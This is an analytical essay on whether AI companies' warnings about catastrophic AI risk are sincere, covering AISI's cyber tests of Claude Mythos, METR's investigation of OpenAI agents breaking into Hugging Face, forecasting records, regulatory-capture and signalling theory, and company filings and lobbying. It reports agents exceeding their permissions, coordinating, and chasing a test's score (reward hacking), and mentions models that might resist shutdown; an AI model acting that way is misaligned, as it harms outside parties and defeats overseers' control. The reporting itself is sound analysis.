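The developers have been more worried than the trial alone would justify. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model would help people with some scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. Saying that something can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen, and newspapers don't always preserve the difference.

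By June 2026 Anthropic was making a stronger claim, that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders can't easily repeat such tests. However, a company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to announce that its model had not crossed the more alarming threshold. The early warnings seem to have overstated the danger from beginners, while the danger from trained groups is still uncertain.

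### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview resembled the GPT-2 episode, and critics again suspected a sales pitch. This time, an outside body had early access: the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has measured AI models' hacking skills with its own tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tasks. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI's task was to find out whether the model was a real advance, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

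AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. It solved more than 85% of the easier "Apprentice" challenges, but several rivals did about as well, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* Mythos did not clearly stand out from other models on short, isolated tasks.

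The second test was harder because the model had to take over a company's network in 32 steps, each depending on the ones before, in a simulation called "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", but noted that such skills were already improving fast.

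In a later round, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Two equally good models given ten attempts each would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time, so the rise is weaker evidence of improvement than finishing "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before.

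OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had therefore not invented the danger, because a competitor with no interest in supporting its story had built a model with the same ability. But the result also means that withholding one company's model could only briefly delay the spread of such skills.

The simulations had no active defenders or security monitoring, which made them easier to attack than well-defended systems. Journalists interpreted this limit differently. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the question was still open because AISI could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* went further and said that the model couldn't reliably do so. Quinn's reading is better, since the simulations didn't test Mythos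 against defenders.

Anthropic had also claimed that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding unknown flaws in real software. These simulations did not directly test that claim. Evidence for it has to come from the software's owners, who can confirm that a flaw exists and needs repair.

Anthropic has since released models of the same class to the public with safeguards against misuse. A critic can see this as proof that the original warning was a sales pitch, and Anthropic can say that it used the delay to build the safeguards. Both explanations fit these events, and deciding between them would require knowing what people would have done with an unrestricted Mythos in April, which nobody tested. The warning about what the model could do was broadly accurate, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from it.

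### Agents outside their limits

Warnings about losing control of machines, like Norbert Wiener's in 1960, were thought experiments for decades. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had accessed outside systems without permission. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days, is the most serious case with a published outside investigation.

For that investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could remove material from the report before publication, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from what the report notes. The investigators specialise in the dangers of AI, and a dramatic finding would make their work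 look more important. OpenAI had the opposite interest, and it also published an account of the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them. This is close to Wiener's fear of a machine that pursues the purpose it was given instead of the one its operators meant. The designers wanted to measure hacking skill, the agents pursued the score, and an outside company suffered the break-in. The incident does not resemble stories in which a machine comes to hate people or plans to rule them.

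There are good reasons not to read too much into the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their instructions had primed them to break into computers, and an agent that books flights might never behave this way. The cause is also unclear. According to The Decoder, METR says a proper inquiry should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether agents had actively deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

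People who warned about loss of control predicted that capable systems would exceed their instructions, work together and get around the barriers meant to contain them. Systems have now done this, at least in a test. The same people also warned that humans might be unable to stop such systems. That has not happened so far, since the companies could still pause training and cancel a release afterwards.

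### What a quiet year proves

None of these cases directly tests the warning that AI could kill everyone. A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence against most long-range forecasts, so it usually should not be counted as another failure in the doomers' track record, which Jensen Huang called "horrible".

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years, close to the figure from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. If the danger is the same every year, the annual chance *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.9, so *h* is about 1%. The forecaster therefore gives any one year about a 99% chance of passing without catastrophe, while a sceptic who puts the danger at zero gives it 100%. After a year without catastrophe, the odds that the forecaster is right rather than the sceptic should fall by about 1%.

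The table shows how this affects the view of a reader who starts out thinking the forecaster and the sceptic are equally likely to be right.

| Forecast chance of catastrophe in ten years | Chance per year | Reader's trust in the forecaster after one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 44.3% | 9.1% |

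Ten years without a catastrophe would largely discredit a forecaster who had put the chance of one in that period at 90%, but would barely count against one who had put it at 10%. If the second forecaster kept predicting about 1% a year, it would take some 66 years without a catastrophe to halve the odds that they were right. Early years are even less informative if most of the danger lies later, when the models are more powerful. And nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so only the sceptics could ever be seen to be right on that question.

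The 10% figure could still be wrong. Waiting can barely test it, so it doesn't deserve extra belief for having survived this long. Events along the way are more informative. If someone thinks the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely if the warnings are right as if they are wrong, the attack should double their odds that the warnings are right, which cancels out the effect of those 66 quiet years. People will disagree about the strength of this evidence, and may put the ratio at two, ten, or barely more than one.

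### The sceptics' record

Sceptics' forecasts have had much less scrutiny, partly because many sceptics only make claims with no date attached, such as "this is hype". When sceptics have made specific predictions, the results have been mixed, and their predictions about what AI would be able to do have often been poor.

The researchers who called GPT-2 nothing special were right that it was not very novel technically, since it was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but they missed what its size implied. OpenAI had written in its GPT-2 announcement that it expected performance to improve with more computing power and data, and larger versions of the same kind of model led to ChatGPT. Howard's predictions were more accurate than either camp's. He said he was sure that people would use such models maliciously, and they did, though his idea that the models would be a powerful tool for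 disinformation has held up less well.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known critics of the extinction warnings, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering questions about this example.

The economist Bryan Caplan bet money on his doubts about AI, on clearer terms than most people who accuse others of exaggeration have offered. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams before 2029. That March, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam ChatGPT had taken.

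The best comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran in 2022. It asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics, to predict AI's results on several tests. Both groups underestimated the results. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

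The sceptics have done better at predicting AI's effects on society. Those who doubted that GPT-2 would flood the world with effective propaganda were right, and those who doubted that unemployment would soar have been right so far. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 McCrory predicted AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the next year. The rate had fallen slightly by November, but his forecast, like Amodei's, could still prove wrong.

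The superforecasters also put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters' wrong forecasts about AI's abilities are a reason to trust their lower number somewhat less, but only a weak one, because a person can misjudge how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that people will keep it under control.

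## Motives and signals: what theory says about company warnings

A forecaster can be honest and wrong, so the accuracy of past warnings can't show whether AI executives believe the new ones. Critics usually argue instead that a warning benefits the company, and infer that the company issued it for that reason. The benefits they name are free advertising, rules that keep out rivals, and a public too preoccupied with future risks to complain about current problems.

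### Rules that keep out rivals

The charge of regulatory capture depends on three premises:

1. Strict safety rules burden small developers more than large ones.
2. Warnings of catastrophe make strict rules more likely.
3. A large developer gains when smaller competitors give up or never start.

*Conclusion:* large developers gain by warning of catastrophe.

If a safety rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the rule, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and the economics blog Knowledge Problem applies the idea to AI.

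In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler asked why the American oil industry had sought import quotas instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices but were worth only as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash. He answered that refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it, and that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

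Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, which wanted low limits. He compared 48 states and found stricter limits where rail journeys were short, because trucks threatened the railways most there. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

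He inferred the railways' influence from a pattern in the rules, without needing to know what railway managers believed about road safety. The same method would work for AI. An investigator could compare the rules a company supports with those it opposes, and see whether danger or competition better explains the difference.

Half a century later, an essay in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman gives a more moderate version of Stigler's argument, summarised by Conversable Economist (2022), in which a rule can make people safer and still favour big firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. A rule that would help Anthropic could therefore also protect people.

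In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explains how such rules win support. He had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting businesses to welcome his efforts to remove expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally where bars had to close on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for Sunday closing on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it shut down their competitors.

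The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, in June 2023. His Baptists are the people spreading what he considers a moral panic, and his bootleggers are those who exploit it, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He warned that chief executives stood to profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", as quoted by Fortune (2023). His firm invests in start-ups, which such a cartel would shut out.

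Yandle's theory undermines the warnings less than Andreessen's use of it suggests. The Baptists in it are sincere, and the theory doesn't imply that alcohol is harmless. It also offers no way to tell whether an AI executive who would profit from regulation is only a bootlegger or also believes in the danger.

Warning of extinction is also a risky way to obtain a favourable rule, because a company can't control what frightened legislators write. Stigler himself noted that regulation brings an industry delays, interference by outsiders, and extra influence for small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The AI safety laws in California and New York apply mainly to the biggest developers, and a cap on the most advanced models would restrict the leading companies first.

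The capture argument is therefore much stronger against some proposals than others. Requiring every developer to have a licence would protect the firms that already had one, whereas requiring only the largest firms to publish safety plans gives start-ups a small advantage.

### Danger as advertising

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, thinks that AI companies have updated the FUD strategy by raising fears about their own products instead of a competitor's. In his view, a company does this to look like the only one fit to manage the danger. The argument runs roughly as follows:

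1. A product that could cause a catastrophe must be extremely powerful.
2. Customers, investors and job applicants are attracted to powerful technology.
3. A company that warns about its own product also looks responsible.

*Conclusion:* warnings help the company to sell, raise money and hire.

Bristow and colleagues list similar benefits and add that news organisations gain too, because sensational stories attract readers. They also say that academics and charities may unintentionally promote corporate interests whenever they discuss extinction. These benefits exist whether or not the danger is real, so we can't use them to judge whether it is.

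Some of Kherroubi Garcia's evidence doesn't fit his theory. He includes the March 2023 call for a moratorium, but the Future of Life Institute, which published it, has no product to advertise. He also advises readers to interpret companies' public announcements as attempts to accumulate wealth. Anyone who does so will count every announcement as support for the theory, even an announcement that a company is shutting down its best model.

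The argument also conflates two kinds of danger. A company that calls its model too good at hacking is boasting about a skill that customers might want to buy, but a company that warns that its model may ignore instructions is admitting a defect, which it would hardly want to advertise. The marketing explanation therefore fits the announcement of Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld for its hacking skills, better than it fits warnings about loss of control.

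Such warnings can also cost a company money. A hospital or bank that believes them may postpone a contract or choose a simpler system. If the model later causes harm, an injured person's lawyer can quote the warning to show that the company foresaw the risk. A warning label sometimes protects a seller because the customer has accepted the danger, but that defence is much weaker against people who never bought the product.

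None of this proves that the warnings lose money overall, because the passages that worry a hospital may excite some investors. But a critic who claims the warnings are profitable has to count the losses as well as the benefits.

### Distraction from present harms

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument in a form that a reader can check step by step:

1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, (c) lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and (d) leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
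2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

*Conclusion:* talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and so is a target of the argument.

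They accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase. They agree that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that the tobacco and energy industries were also influential and usually played down risks. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes.

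They make a more original argument against the claim about companies. A firm that talked about extinction to protect itself would be taking a risk, because alarmed politicians might well regulate its current products more strictly too. They also cite a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that wanted the public to think about catastrophe would have had less reason to silence employees who worried about it.

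The reply has gaps. OpenAI might have wanted to choose which dangers the public heard about, in which case silencing employees would be consistent with issuing its own warnings. One governor's decisions are weak evidence about Brussels, where Kayser-Bril thinks the distraction worked. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some distraction is possible, since a regulator who worries about rogue AI may put less effort into cleaning biased training data. The experiments in Zurich found little sign of distraction among the public, but they didn't test officials.

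Kayser-Bril cites a precedent for the strategy. He writes that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a system for sending passenger capsules through tubes, in 2013 to derail California's plan for a high-speed railway. Even if that was Musk's aim, construction of the railway began in 2015. Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors and never exaggerated it, which he takes as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. It is also a reason to doubt that the strategy works, because an industry with decades of experience in managing public fear apparently never thought it worth trying.

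### Why a motive proves so little

Suppose a man who sells burglar alarms tells you there were ten burglaries in your street last year. He has an obvious motive to say so, but that doesn't affect whether the number is right, and you can check it against police records. Nor does his motive show that he is lying, because someone worried by those records might well go into the alarm business.

A motive is still relevant when nobody can check the claim. If there were no police records, it would make sense to give the salesman's word less weight than a neighbour's. But that means going back towards what you thought before he spoke, not concluding that your street is safe.

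Andreessen complained that people who fear extinction from AI have no testable hypothesis, so he chose to "question their motives". His complaint about testing is partly fair. But if nobody can test the claim that AI will destroy the world, questioning motives can't establish his own claim that it won't.

People who offer reassurance have motives too. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that tobacco companies told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies denied their products' link to climate change despite knowing better. AI researchers and executives have careers, reputations and shares that depend on unobstructed development. Nvidia and Andreessen's firm have similar interests.

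Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous. His version of the argument about sceptics' motives has the same limits as everyone else's, since a sceptic with shares in an AI company can still be right. In a later survey of the sceptics' arguments, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. That is the better approach, but they don't quite keep to it, because in their introduction they promise to reveal the critics' motivations "implicitly".

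Companies have often lied to make their products look safer than they were, but seldom to make them look more dangerous. Without other information about an industry, this is some reason to be more suspicious of its reassurances than of its warnings, though the AI industry may be an exception.

### Beliefs that happen to be convenient

An executive could believe a warning about AI partly because it suits him. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to scrutinize welcome conclusions less closely than unwelcome ones. The argument over sincerity usually overlooks this possibility and assumes that he either believes the warning or is pretending.

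Yampolskiy uses the idea against sceptics, quoting another researcher's suggestion that people may reject the possibility of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of their own worth. But the same process could affect the people who issue warnings, since it is flattering to think that your work will decide the fate of humanity. For the head of an AI company, it is also convenient to think that the technology is terribly dangerous but that someone will build it anyway, so it should be their company. That conclusion lets them treat the danger as a reason to continue rather than stop.

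A person who sincerely holds a convenient belief isn't lying, so he will say the same thing in private as on television. Private remarks that match the public ones therefore rule out cynicism but not self-deception. An investigator looking for self-deception would check for uneven standards. If an executive immediately accepts a worrying experiment that supports a rule he wants, but keeps finding faults in an equally good experiment that would delay his product, he is probably reasoning towards what suits him.

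Self-deception doesn't clear an executive of fear-mongering, since a sincere speaker who should have known better is guilty of it too.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much an interested person can reveal through what is now called cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can verify. Sam Altman's assurance to American lawmakers in May 2023, "We don't wanna slow down smaller startups," is an example. An executive hoping for a cartel would say the same thing as an honest one.

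In the simplest version of the model, an expert knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A policymaker wants the response to match the danger, but the expert wants it higher by an amount *b* that both of them know. The expert can't credibly report the exact danger, because he would inflate the number and the policymaker would discount it.

The expert can still convey something if *b* is small. When *b* is 0.1, the most he can credibly communicate is whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The policymaker then chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no preference between them. He prefers 0.15 if the danger is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie about the range. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the policymaker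 can learn nothing from what he says.

A biased expert can be worth listening to, provided his interests aren't too far from the public's. He is more believable when he calls a risk "serious" than when he puts it at "37%", so vagueness is not always a sign of FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt). This is hard to apply to AI because people don't know *b*, the gap between the expert's interests and the public's. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants more regulation than the public needs, while Trump thinks regulation would ruin the companies. They disagree about whether *b* is positive or negative, so they can't both be discounting the warnings in the right direction.

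Actions can reveal more than words if they require some sacrifice. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence illustrated this with an example about education. Suppose able workers produce 2 units of value and the rest produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Getting a qualification takes effort equivalent to 0.75 units for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has it and 1 to everyone else, only able workers gain by getting it, so it identifies them even if it teaches them nothing useful.

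The qualification works because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it, and it would not distinguish them. In the case of AI companies, a believer and a cynic who delay the same product lose the same sales, but the believer has more reason to delay because he thinks it reduces the chance of disaster. A cynic would delay only if he expected to gain in some other way, for example through publicity.

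*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI. Open Philanthropy paid to start CSET. According to 80,000 Hours, co-author Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board in 2023. The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if they don't follow through, and it distinguishes four kinds.

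| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public promise | Publicly committing to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future | Continuing to verify how AI systems behave |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the money | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

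A cynical company could fake some of these signals more easily than others. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this "fakeability", meaning how easily a company can send a signal without taking the action it is supposed to represent. A promise is easy to fake if the company can rewrite it later and suffer only a few days of bad press. Testing facilities are harder to fake, but they also help a company find ordinary faults, so a firm with no fear of catastrophe might build them anyway. CSET itself cautions that signals can be noisy and that companies may not see the costs the way governments do.

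Costly signals are also a partial test for convenient beliefs. Someone who believes in a danger because it brings him attention has less reason to keep believing in it when doing so costs him a billion dollars, so if he accepts that loss, he probably didn't believe in it only for the attention.

### Putting numbers on a warning

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning or a delay should change someone's mind. Start with the odds that an executive is sincere, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

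posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if he is sincere ÷ probability of the evidence if he is not)

The following figures are invented. Suppose a sincere executive has a 0.8 probability of warning of catastrophe in an interview, and an insincere one has a 0.6 probability, because warnings make good publicity. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. Suppose also that a sincere executive has a 0.3 probability of delaying a profitable product, and an insincere one has a 0.1 probability. The likelihood ratio for a delay is 3. Together, a warning and a delay multiply the odds that the executive is sincere by 4.

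A reader who starts at even odds ends at 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A suspicious reader who starts at a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, ends at 4 to 9, or about 31%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Reader who began at 50% | Reader who began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview only | 1.33 | 57% | 13% |
| Delay only | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Both | 4 | 80% | 31% |

The two readers still disagree about whether the executive is probably sincere, although they have seen the same evidence and used the same ratios, and neither has reasoned badly. More evidence of the same quality would eventually lead them to agree, but one interview and one delay are not enough.

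Not delaying a product is only weak evidence of insincerity. In this example, 70% of sincere executives and 90% of insincere ones wouldn't delay, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. A reader who knew only this and began 50% confident that an executive was sincere would end up about 44% confident.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among insincere executives, those who give the interview are just as likely as the rest to delay the product, and that the same holds among sincere ones. That could easily be false, because a publicity department might plan the delay and the interview as one campaign. If every insincere executive who delayed a product also gave an interview about it, the probability of seeing both from an insincere executive would be 0.1 instead of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The combined ratio would fall from 4 to 2.4, and the reader who began at 50% would end at about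 71%.

Repeated warnings violate the assumption of independence more severely. An executive who has chosen a message will repeat it whether or not he believes it, so a tenth interview adds almost nothing to the first. Ten independent interviews would multiply the odds by almost 18 and raise a reader's estimate from 50% to 95%.

The result also depends heavily on how often insincere companies delay products, which they may do because of bugs, chip shortages or trouble with regulators. Apple and Meta both held back AI features in Europe without claiming that the features could be catastrophic. If an insincere executive would delay with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the interview and the delay together only double the odds, and a reader who began at 50% ends at 67%. To estimate that probability properly, someone would have to count the delays at companies whose leaders dismiss the danger and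 find out what each delay cost.

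## Private statements, lobbying and costly decisions of AI company leaders

If AI executives only pretend to fear their technology, the pretence is most likely to show when they write in private, answer to a court or a regulator, or stand to lose money. The public record covers OpenAI's emails and Anthropic's finances in detail, but contains much less about Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

### Warnings from before there was a product

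In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. OpenAI was founded that December, so he had no model to advertise when he wrote the posts. But by May he was proposing an AI laboratory to Elon Musk, whose fears about AI were well known. Musk later claimed in a lawsuit that Altman had played on those fears to win his support, so the posts are weaker evidence of Altman's sincerity than their date alone would suggest.

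Dario Amodei's early work is a better test. In June 2016, while he was at Google, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot to illustrate how AI could cause accidents. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had instructed it to avoid doing so. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. They called the second fault reward hacking, and it resembles what METR thinks OpenAI's agents were doing ten years later when they broke into Hugging Face.

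"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is calm in tone. Amodei and his co-authors avoided extreme scenarios because they thought these led to imprecise speculation. He was evidently worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal long before he had a company. His language became more alarming later, when he had a company to promote but also far more capable models to worry about.

In a 2011 online interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century and guessed that the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017.

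These statements make it unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to sell their current products. But the statements are poor evidence of what the leaders believe now, because people's opinions can change when they become billionaires.

### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case made many of the founders' private messages public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. AI executives still give much the same reason for continuing to develop it.

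Much of the correspondence is about who would control the technology. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, told Musk that they wanted to avoid a "dictatorship" built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They thought he was asking for too much power over it. In the same email they questioned Altman's motives, asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

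In private notes unsealed in January 2026, Brockman asked what would bring him a billion dollars. He was writing for himself, so this is good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but it is not evidence that he didn't also fear AI.

Musk's lawyers could demand internal documents, and an email in which Altman called the danger a sales pitch would have helped their case a great deal. No such email has become public, and its absence may be the most useful evidence on this question. It somewhat supports the view that Altman was sincere, but both sides chose their exhibits to argue about money and control, and careful people don't write such things down.

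The case damaged Altman's credibility in general. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's board accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". A law firm's review had concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. If Sutskever was right, that is a reason to doubt Altman's reassurances as well as his warnings.

### What Anthropic told investors

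Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering, a Form S-1, on 26 October 2026. US law makes a company liable if its prospectus leaves out something important, so executives can't be as selective in it as they can on a podcast.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company acknowledged this concern "within our organization". Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance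 industry could cover.

A long list of risks in a share offering filing is weaker evidence of what a company believes than it looks. The law punishes companies for omitting risks but hardly ever for exaggerating them, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Still, SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted only 38 of its filing's more than 250 pages to risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

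Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of control as ordinary ones, and played the danger down "quite a lot". If he is right, the filing counts against the theory that AI companies talk about danger as a form of advertising. A prospectus is partly a sales document, and a company that thought talk of doom attracted investors would have included more of it.

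It also suggests that investors got a milder account than the public did. The two accounts differ seriously on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz reports that this is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and in a second essay in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He could consistently want a limit on everyone while preparing to compete without one, but investors and voters would have come away with different ideas of his intentions.

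Critics suspect that the warnings were meant to help the share sale. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the filing. Within days it published an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the risk of losing control of self-improving AI. 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Calls for Pausing Frontier AI Development as It Files for IPO* (2026) noted the timing.

If the warnings were meant to raise Anthropic's share price, they did not visibly succeed. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that estimates of the company's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, a period that includes Amodei's loudest warning. Slower growth probably explains much of the fall, since revenue rose by 145% in the second quarter but only 45% in the third.

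OpenAI, which plans to delay its own listing until 2027, has no equivalent document. Google's parent company, Alphabet, files annual reports under similar legal duties. Its report for 2023, the year Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Statement on AI Risk, mentioned AI's effects on human rights, privacy and employment, but not extinction. Meta's reports list problems such as bias, harmful content and copyright, which fits what Zuckerberg says in public.

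### Lobbying on AI laws

Altman told American senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and two weeks later he signed the Statement on AI Risk. In June, TIME revealed that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. The company had argued in a 2022 paper sent to officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google had also wanted the main duties to fall on the businesses that used general-purpose models for risky purposes.

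California's SB 1047 would have required safety precautions for the most expensive models. It was a clearer test because it dealt with catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, saying that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he did not formally endorse it. Musk supported the bill, which would have applied to xAI.

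The European code in the table is a voluntary guide, published in July 2025, to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The last column covers proposals for federal law to override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

| Company | European code, 2025 | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Federal override of state laws, 2025 |
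|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| OpenAI | Signed | Opposed | Wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Asked for an override |
| Google | Signed | Opposed | No prominent position | Asked for an override |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Musk in favour | No prominent position | No prominent position |
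| Meta | Refused | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it passed | Lobbied for the ban |

OpenAI has the widest gap between its warnings and its lobbying. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", though he had proposed something close to that two years earlier. He may have changed his mind, or licensing may have been easy to praise when nobody was about to introduce it. By September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI was again asking for mandatory national rules.

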